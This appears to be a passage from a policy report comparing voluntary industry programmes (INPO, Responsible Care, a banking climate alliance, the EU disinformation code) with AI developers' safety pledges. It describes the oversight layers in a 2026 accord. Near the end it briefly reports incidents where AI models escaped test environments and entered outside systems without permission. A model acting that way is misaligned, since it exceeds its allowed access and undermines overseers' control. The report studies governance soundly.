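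One possible reason for the contrast is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and is impossible to hide, so the company has good reason to follow shared advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people. AI developers might likewise follow a coalition's advice on protecting their models from theft but ignore its advice on risks that fall mainly on the public. Audits and penalties would then matter most for the advice on public risks.

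Both studies mostly cover years before certification became compulsory, so they provide little evidence about what certification added. The clearest test would follow the same companies before and after they had to be certified. It would also have to track companies that resigned before being certified, because if the worst performers left, the members' average performance would rise even if no company had changed.

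### Programmes that expelled members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes in a study of over 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises the results: firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules.

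This fits the theory of screening, since a company that doesn't intend to comply has less to gain from a programme that might publicly expel it. But Lenox rightly presents the link with expulsion as speculation. The sample may include thousands of firms, but it covers only four programmes, and they differed in many other ways.

The textile industry's programme, for instance, was optional even for members of its trade association, and about a third took part. Nash notes that these firms tended to supply clothing companies such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. The firms might have joined to meet these customers' expectations, whether or not the programme expelled anybody. Chemical and forestry companies sold mainly to other manufacturers and joined largely because of public hostility to their industries. Either expulsion or these different reasons for joining could explain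 who joined each programme.

The study also compares firms that joined with firms that didn't, so it is evidence about selection and can't show whether the threat of expulsion made any given member cleaner or more likely to stay. Lenox suggests that the largest companies, such as Dow and DuPont, stayed in Responsible Care despite the laggards because they had the most to lose if the industry had a bad reputation. Their departure would probably have ended the programme. An AI coalition might similarly depend on a few leading developers that people associate with the technology, and those members would be the hardest to expel.

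### Outside audits under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that any organisation can adopt. A facility must set up a system for identifying and managing its effects on the environment, and an outside auditor must certify the system. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no fixed limit on emissions. The audit is company-chosen, since the facility selects and pays the auditor.

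Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) covered over 3,000 facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited enforcement, which requires outside audits but doesn't make facilities publish the results.

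Facilities that were already improving might have been more likely to seek a certificate, which would produce the same pattern even if certification did nothing. To account for this, Potoski and Prakash modelled the decision to join along with its results, controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and still found the effect. These two studies are therefore the best evidence among the industry studies that a programme with outside audits changed what members did, although a statistical correction is less reliable than random assignment.

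These studies can't show that the audits were responsible, because every certified facility had both an audit and a management system, and there was no comparison group with the system alone. Potoski and Prakash emphasise reputation. They treat the standard as a club good, because customers and regulators think better of certified facilities, and uncertified ones don't share the benefit. Responsible Care, by contrast, was meant to improve the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that never joined. If this was the important difference, an AI coalition would need to check its members' work and also give them something that outsiders lacked, such as a certificate that large customers asked for.

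The benefit could also give facilities a reason to keep their certificates, but the two studies compare certified facilities with uncertified ones and don't measure how long facilities stayed in the scheme.

### Early and late joiners of a climate programme

The American government's Climate Challenge programme asked electric utilities to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily, with no penalties for those that didn't. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 133 utilities from 1995 to 2000 and found that those that joined at the start were more likely to make real efforts to cut emissions, while those that joined later tended to take part only symbolically.

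All participants faced the same undemanding terms, so the terms can't explain the difference between early and late joiners. Early joiners were under more political pressure in their home states, and may have expected regulation if they did nothing. Once they had made the programme respectable, other utilities could share the credit by signing up. The group's reputation then depended on work that only some members were doing.

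An AI coalition therefore has reason not to judge an undemanding pledge by its first signatories, which may be the developers that were already careful or under the most scrutiny. Those that sign two years later may behave quite differently. The coalition also has reason to check late joiners at least as closely as founders, though it will be tempted to do the opposite if it is trying to grow. As in the ISO 14001 studies, the result concerns what participants did, not whether they stayed.

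### Where the studies agree and where they clash

In the industry studies, programmes without checks consistently attracted companies that wanted the reputation without the work. Such companies were in Responsible Care from the beginning and joined the climate programme later. There is also fairly consistent evidence that strict terms change who joins. Programmes that used expulsion had cleaner firms, and students in the laboratory sorted themselves into costly and cheap groups.

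The studies reach different conclusions about whether joining a voluntary programme can improve a company's behaviour. Facilities certified under ISO 14001 became cleaner, but Responsible Care's members didn't. Outside audits are a plausible explanation, though the two programmes also offered different benefits to different kinds of companies. The accident results complicate this explanation, because they suggest that Responsible Care did change its members' behaviour where their own interests were at stake, largely without outside audits.

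The commune studies give mixed results on whether demanding requirements help a group last. Requirements predicted survival among nineteenth-century religious communes but not secular ones, and neither fees nor income sharing clearly predicted survival in the 1990s. An AI coalition resembles the secular communes in having no shared faith, but its requirements could be useful in themselves, unlike most of the communes' taboos. The ISO 14001 results are therefore probably a better guide for developers than the commune results, at least on compliance.

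None of these studies compares member retention under strict and easy terms. The resignations from Responsible Care suggest that some companies leave when a programme becomes stricter. Expulsions also reduce retention by definition, even when they keep polluters from joining.

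## Case histories of three voluntary industry groups

Letters, ratings and resignation dates can show why a particular company stayed in a group or left it, which the statistical studies couldn't. The three groups fared very differently. Every American nuclear operator has stayed in a demanding safety institute. A climate alliance of banks lost its largest American members in about a month and closed before the end of the following year. Most of the big online platforms remained in a European code on disinformation but dropped nearly a third of their promises.

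### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said the industry had to police its own standards as well as obey stricter government rules. Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO lists its members' duties in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Members must open their plants to inspection, fix the problems that inspectors find, run accredited training, and report accidents and faults, the most urgent within six business days. They must also act on INPO's two most serious kinds of warning. Their dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, and they lend it about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24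 months at a time.

Around 2010, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. INPO now alternates full peer reviews with smaller visits, and may send a team of only four to a plant that is doing well.

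Inspectors grade each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. The chairman of one utility said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units, but was less sure about two of his coal-fired ones.

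A utility that neglects its duties to INPO faces penalties beyond embarrassment. INPO sends its reports to the industry's collective insurer, and bad results affect a member's premiums. INPO can also complain to the utility's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. If so, a utility that left could lose its plant. According to INPO, no company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant has ever left.

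INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what happens when a member resists. One exception is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), president of the company that ran the plant, forwarded to the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounting three years of warnings. Inspectors noticed declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, and its managers became defensive. The grade improved to 4 in late 1986. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. General Electric engineers the company had hired to improve the operators' conduct had gone to the NRC after failing to get managers to act.

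Pate took the matter to a committee of the company's board that August. Inspectors gave the plant another rating of 5 in September, and in January 1988 Pate asked the company to show his criticisms to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million.

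Claims Journal credited INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to private peer review rather than to federal authority or penalties. But at Peach Bottom, more than two years of private criticism failed to solve the problem, and the reactors stopped only after a federal order. The oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom kept its licence to run for over a year after its first 5. INPO may have become stricter since then. The case may also make INPO look weaker than it was, because a plant that improved quietly after a bad grade would have left no public record.

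### Why nuclear utilities stayed

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presented INPO as a surprising success of "communitarian regulation", in which an industry polices itself as a community. The book's title refers to how an accident at one plant can turn the public against all the utilities. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which led Germany to phase out its own nuclear plants. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, operators also share the cost of large claims after an accident at any one plant.

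This explains why utilities want to inspect one another, but not why each one complies, since a careless utility could still free-ride. Insurance premiums, embarrassing grades and the threat of a call to the board or the NRC give each utility its own reasons to comply.

Members also save money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Utilities therefore recover part of the cost of compliance by selling more electricity.

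The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement a regulator but can't replace one. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. After the banks misjudged the housing market, the regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO's appeal to newcomers is less certain. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Most would-be developers have never built a reactor, so they have no licence or insurance premiums to protect. The supplier programme also differs from full membership, and some of the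 nine may still join. But their hesitation suggests that INPO has kept all its members partly because existing operators already face pressure from insurers and regulators.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI). It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets, the first within 18 months of joining. UNEP FI counts more than 500 industry-specific targets, or between three and four per bank.

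Each bank chose its own targets and reported its own progress. Nobody from a rival bank examined its loans the way a nuclear inspector would examine a reactor. A bank that left lost only the goodwill that membership had earned it among customers and investors who cared about the climate. It could keep its targets and continue using the alliance's published guidance.

The departures began after Donald Trump won the American presidential election in November 2024. Chronicle India's *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* lists six large American banks among those that left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. All six left between early December and early January. Canadian and Japanese banks followed in the first months of 2025.

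In April 2025, the alliance loosened its terms with new guidance that gave banks more flexibility, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports, and no longer required targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The departures continued, with HSBC, Barclays and UBS leaving in July and August. On 27 August the alliance suspended its activities and asked its members whether to replace membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025). They agreed to the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

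### Burden, politics or weak benefits

The alliance grew to nearly 150 members under these duties, which suggests that the duties themselves did not drive banks out. The burden may have grown as the 2030 targets approached, but it did so for European banks too. ESG Dive (2025) describes an exodus that began in the United States and then spread to Canada, which fits political pressure better. It also notes that a similar group for asset managers suspended its activities soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025. That group served a different industry and had different requirements, but it faced much the same opposition.

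Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. This accusation makes it harder to separate the effects of the duties from those of the pressure. Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between competitors, so a group that only published advice would have been harder to attack. The duties may have mattered more because they gave opponents a legal argument than because of the work they required.

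Moderate pressure was enough to make members leave, partly because they gained little from membership and forfeited almost nothing by leaving. Each departure also made membership less impressive for those that remained. A nuclear utility under similar political attack would still have had to consider how leaving would affect its insurance.

Banks kept leaving after the alliance loosened its terms, but this is only moderate evidence against the explanation that they left because the terms were too demanding. More banks might have left if the terms had stayed the same. The largest American banks had also left before the change, and looser terms did not address the politicians who objected to the alliance's existence. In the Magdeburg experiment, halving the coalition's demands also did not attract more members, though the students faced no outside pressure.

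### The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, online platforms and advertisers agreed on the first version of the code in 2018, and a much stronger version followed in 2022. The new version had 44 commitments divided into 128 measures, such as labelling political advertisements, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. Each signatory chose which measures to accept for each of its services and then published reports on its own progress.

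Twitter signed the 2022 version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and withdrew in May 2023, about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code's terms had not changed in the meantime, and it contained no penalty for leaving. Twitter, now called X, still had to obey the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society.

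In February 2025, the European Commission and national regulators agreed to make the code part of the DSA system from 1 July. The signatories had asked for this, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports*. They stood to gain because full adherence could now count as evidence that a platform was reducing its risks. But independent auditors would also check every year whether the largest platforms were keeping the commitments they had chosen. After a negative finding, the law gives a platform one month to respond to the auditors' recommendations.

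Joining remained voluntary. But a platform that stayed out would have to show that it was doing something equivalent, as one expert explained in Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*. All the major platforms except X agreed to the conversion, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

Before the conversion, the companies revised their lists of measures. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the measures chosen in 2022 and 2025 for 11 services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The average number per service fell by 31 per cent, from 77 to 53. The organisation campaigns for stronger enforcement and has signed the code itself, but it took its figures from the companies' own documents.

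| Subject of the measures | Average per service, 2022 | Average per service, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Help for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Placement of advertisements | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Code's public website | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
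| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Code's permanent task force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The companies mostly kept the measures on meetings and reports. They made the deepest cuts to measures that would have let outsiders check content, study data or trace political money. Every service dropped the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data.

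Their reasons varied. Google said the fact-checking measures were not relevant or practicable for its search engine and YouTube. Microsoft said such measures were out of proportion to the risk on LinkedIn, although LinkedIn's own assessment rated the risk from election misinformation as high. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they banned such advertisements. That is a better reason, though the bans still need enforcing. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments only on condition that similar services did the same, so one company's withdrawal could set off another's.

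### Audits or American politics

Both the coming audits and American politics could explain the cuts. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures, complaining that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025, two weeks after Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and two days after Trump took office. The deepest cuts were to fact-checking, which Trump's supporters had attacked as censorship.

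Comparing Meta's services offers a rough way to separate the effect of audits from that of politics. Facebook and Instagram, which faced the audits, cut their measures by 14 and 15 per cent. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International treats as outside the DSA's scope in principle, cut theirs by 9 per cent. All four had the same owner and faced the same political pressures, so the difference is what one would expect if audits discouraged commitments. But the difference is small, and the messaging services each dropped three measures from much shorter lists that had less to do with fact-checking.

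Meta also kept most of its fact-checking measures in Europe, while warning that it might reconsider. Microsoft, which had made no comparable public announcement, cut the commitments of all three of its services by more than half. If the cuts were simply political, Meta's would probably have been deeper than Microsoft's.

Counting signatories would miss nearly all of this. X was the only major platform to leave the code entirely, but many of the others withdrew from some of its commitments. An AI coalition that lets developers choose from a list of obligations would need to track which ones each developer accepts, as well as how many developers belong.

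### Comparing the three

| | Nuclear institute | Banking alliance | Disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members owed | Inspections, repairs, data and staff | Their own climate targets | Measures chosen from a list |
| Who checked | INPO staff and other utilities' employees | Mainly the banks themselves | The platforms themselves, then auditors from July 2025 |
| What a defector lost | Cheap insurance, or perhaps any insurance | Some goodwill | Some goodwill, and later an easier way to show compliance with the law |
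| Who left | No licence holder | Many large banks in 2024 and 2025 | Twitter in 2023, while others dropped measures |
| Effect of outside pressure | Encouraged members to stay | Encouraged members to leave | Encouraged them to stay but promise less |

The group with the most demanding duties kept its members best. Its members also had the most to lose by leaving, and it was the only group whose insurers and regulator both supported it from the beginning. The three histories can't show which of these mattered most, because the same group had all three.

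These groups are also well known because of how they turned out. Writers study INPO because it lasted and the banking alliance because it collapsed. Groups that lasted will have features in common, but groups that failed unnoticed may have had the same features. Strict duties aren't necessary to keep a group together, since Responsible Care didn't shrink under its easy early terms.

Single cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. Peach Bottom refutes the claim that strict inspections and peer pressure always make a member comply. The banking alliance shows that looser terms don't always stop members from leaving. Neither case shows how often such failures happen.

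Researchers could get better evidence of why the banks left by comparing departure dates with deadlines. The banks joined at different times, so their first targets fell due at different times. If they left because of the duties, departures should cluster around each bank's own deadlines. If they left because of politics, departures should cluster around the American election regardless of when each bank joined, and banks with more business in the United States should have left sooner. Minutes of board meetings would also help, since a bank may publicly give the explanation that offends the fewest people.

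For the disinformation code, researchers could compare a company's promises in countries with upcoming audits to its promises in countries without them. For INPO, they could record whether the new reactor companies join before or after an insurer or the NRC begins to expect membership. A coalition could produce the clearest evidence by randomly choosing which existing members take on a new duty a year before the others, since both groups would face the same political pressure.

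## What AI developers did under low-cost pledges

The best-documented low-cost pledges by AI developers date from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

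### The 2023 White House commitments

The promises appear in a short document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies undertook to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using outside experts as well as their own staff;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the *weights* of unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy;
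4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, including safety test results;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises would be expensive to keep thoroughly. To protect model weights from its own employees, for example, a company has to restrict who can work with its most valuable asset and monitor those who do. They were still low-cost pledges because they had no penalties or checks and didn't define how much testing or research would be enough. Under the seventh promise, companies "commit generally" to advancing safety research and protecting children, which almost any project would satisfy.

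The July version also had a narrow scope. Its promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without having to test it or report on it. The September version closed much of this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

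### Scores for the sixteen signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their eight promises. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. For instance, they split the promise about weights into three indicators: security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

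A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

On average, companies met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 and Apple last with four. The table groups the companies by when they signed and whether they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

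| Signed | Frontier Model Forum | Companies and scores (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founded it in July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73 | 78 |
| July 2023 | Joined in May 2024 | Amazon 67, Meta 67 | 67 |
| July 2023 | Not a member | Inflection 37 | 37 |
| September 2023 | Not members | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
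| July 2024 | Not a member | Apple 13 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 37 per cent in one place, but their averages work out only if it scored 50.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero. Their second-lowest average was 34 per cent, for the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, with eight companies at zero. They scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and many of those companies earned the points without doing anything. The eight that made such models averaged 84 per cent.

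The results for single indicators vary even more.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses the model isn't suited for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
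| Test for every risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies mostly kept the promises that were easy or good for business. All 16 described what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern of high compliance where a promise requires little change. The last row, on explaining AI to the public, doesn't fit the pattern, since doing so is not much of a burden for a company of this size. Vague wording may matter there as much as the effort required.

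### Forum membership and early signing

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than all ten outsiders, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, at 69 per cent compared with 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, since even the September group had 15 months to publish documents. Early joiners of the American climate programme for electric utilities were also more serious than late joiners.

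These two patterns are hard to separate because every Forum member had signed in July. The only early signatory outside the Forum was Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, and its score of 37 per cent was below the September average. Signing early may not predict a higher score by itself, though one company is very weak evidence.

The Forum may have raised its members' scores, since it publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments and members can copy one another's documents. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring method, because Wang and colleagues awarded the point for having a forum that shares information on risks largely on the basis of Forum membership. But that indicator explains at most 3.3 of the 34 percentage points in the gap.

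Selection probably explains more of the gap between members and outsiders. The Forum is for companies that build the most advanced models, and these have large safety teams and publish long reports with each release. Several of the outsiders mainly build products on other companies' models, so some of the promises made little sense for them. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the scoring period ended, but they were already 26 points ahead of the average outsider. They may have improved that much in seven months, but more likely they were ahead when they joined.

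To settle the question, researchers would need to score the same companies before and after they joined, as King and Lenox did with chemical plants. The existing scores can't even show that the White House pledge changed anything. The search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, months before anyone signed, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

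### What public documents miss

The scores measure what companies disclosed, and companies may have done more or less than that. Only the sixth promise required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other promises without disclosing it and score zero on them. This is most likely for the promise to protect model weights, since a detailed public description of the security might help a thief. The average of 17 per cent is therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that their security was bad. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each found enough that was safe to disclose to meet two of the three indicators.

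The scores can also be too generous, because a company received the point for publishing a description of its testing whether or not the testing was good. OpenAI met all three indicators for testing its models. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. No company would put this in a model report, so the scoring method couldn't have detected it.

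Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other practices undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

A year after the first companies signed, Transformer interviewed Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the laboratories' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws, but not for finding ways to get past a model's safeguards. He said OpenAI's scheme left out problems with its models altogether, yet five months later OpenAI met both of Wang and colleagues' indicators for such schemes. OpenAI may have widened the scheme in the meantime, or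 the two assessments may have set different standards, since the commitments are worded loosely enough that both could be right.

### Promises that companies write themselves

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House promises. The other seven included the American company xAI, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that each company agreed to publish an outline of how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. According to Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

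On paper, this commitment is much costlier than any on the White House list, because a company might have to abandon a model after spending heavily on it. Outsiders can also easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. But each company writes its own framework and decides for itself which risks are too high, so the cost depends on the framework's terms and whether the company later changes them.

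Suppose a developer promises to stop work on any model that scores above 5 on its own ten-point danger scale. Its next model scores 6, and before releasing it the developer announces that its understanding of the risk has improved and that the limit is now 8. The new limit allows a 6, so the developer hasn't broken its policy and remains a signatory in good standing. The change may even be justified, since early danger tests are crude and a limit of 5 could have been too cautious. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer learned something or just wanted to release the model unless an independent party has seen the evidence.

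Anthropic made a prominent pledge in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change. In Han and colleagues' race model, a team that is always safe gets nothing against an unsafe rival. If Anthropic believed that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful developer, its old promise would have been hard to keep and therefore hard to believe. Anthropic also made the change openly, which is better than keeping a strict policy on paper and ignoring it.

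But under the new condition, no developer would have to pause in a close race, when the promise would be needed most, because none would have a significant lead. The conditional promises in the race model also give a rival a reason to agree, whereas a promise to pause only when ahead gives a rival no reason to slow down and may encourage it to catch up.

As Donelan described it, the Seoul promise had no exception for close races, but Anthropic was able to make this revision without losing a deposit or its membership in any coalition. The online platforms that cut back their promises under the European disinformation code had chosen them from a common list, so campaigners could count what each had dropped. When every AI developer writes its own policy, someone has to compare the old and new texts line by line to find what was removed.

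A company can stay in the group that made a promise even if the promise barely limits what it does. It can revise its policy, as Anthropic did. It can do the least that the wording allows, for example by offering rewards for reporting flaws but excluding the most dangerous ones. Or the promise may never apply to it, as with the July 2023 commitments if its models trailed the leaders'.

### Who leaves when little is asked

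Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and other technology companies founded the oldest of these groups, the Partnership on AI, in 2016 as a non-profit to work out good practice. Charities, universities and campaign groups joined them, and by 2024 it had 126 partner organisations.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It complained that civil society had less and less of a role, and that the partnership hadn't changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners systematically. It also wanted outright bans on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, but the partnership did not support such bans. The companies had little reason to leave. People from Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind still sat on the partnership's board in December 2025, nine years after it was founded.

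Weak demands can therefore also drive out members, most likely those who wanted more, as in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment. An AI coalition that loses its most demanding members might look more harmonious afterwards. But one resignation doesn't show that such departures are common, and a campaign group has different interests from a developer.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories of the White House commitments whether they would keep their promises. Its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. By the end of that year, Anthropic had met more than twice as many of Wang and colleagues' indicators as Inflection, and Microsoft almost exactly twice as many. Among these three companies,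 publicly reaffirming the commitments was a poor guide to what a company had done, though with so few the pattern could be chance.

Anthropic and Microsoft remained members after declining to comment, because there was no procedure for leaving or renewing. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. The coalition nominally kept all its members through the change of government, while the average member could show that it had done about half of what it promised.

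### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a pledge of his own, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. All of these companies but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the higher scorers in 2023, did not sign the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. In four cases, Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies therefore had good reason to want to look responsible.

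The Accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

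The companies that signed the Accord made a promise. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* end with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Many summaries, including Infosecurity Magazine's, make the Accord sound more like advice by saying that companies "should" do these things. The promise is weak because, as the National Law Review points out, there is no penalty for breaking it and no government agency to supervise the companies, although Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

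Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checking. The Accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 promises did, because most of them build the most advanced models themselves. It is also somewhat more precise, since it is clear whether a company has an outside auditor. But according to the National Law Review, it sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they may eventually write the rules for their own auditors.

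The public can check little more than it could before, because the auditor reports to the board and the company doesn't have to publish the findings. A good audit could still help a board that wants to know the truth, but the findings don't have to go to an insurer, as a nuclear plant's inspection results do.

### Deadlines for an auditor and a board review

On 3 December 2026, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA. The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which Elon Musk runs.

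| Date | What the companies agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Whether the company names an auditor, but not how much the auditor sees |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical controls | Whether the plan appears, though the controls themselves can come later |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
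| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet and review compliance | Whether the company says that the committee met |

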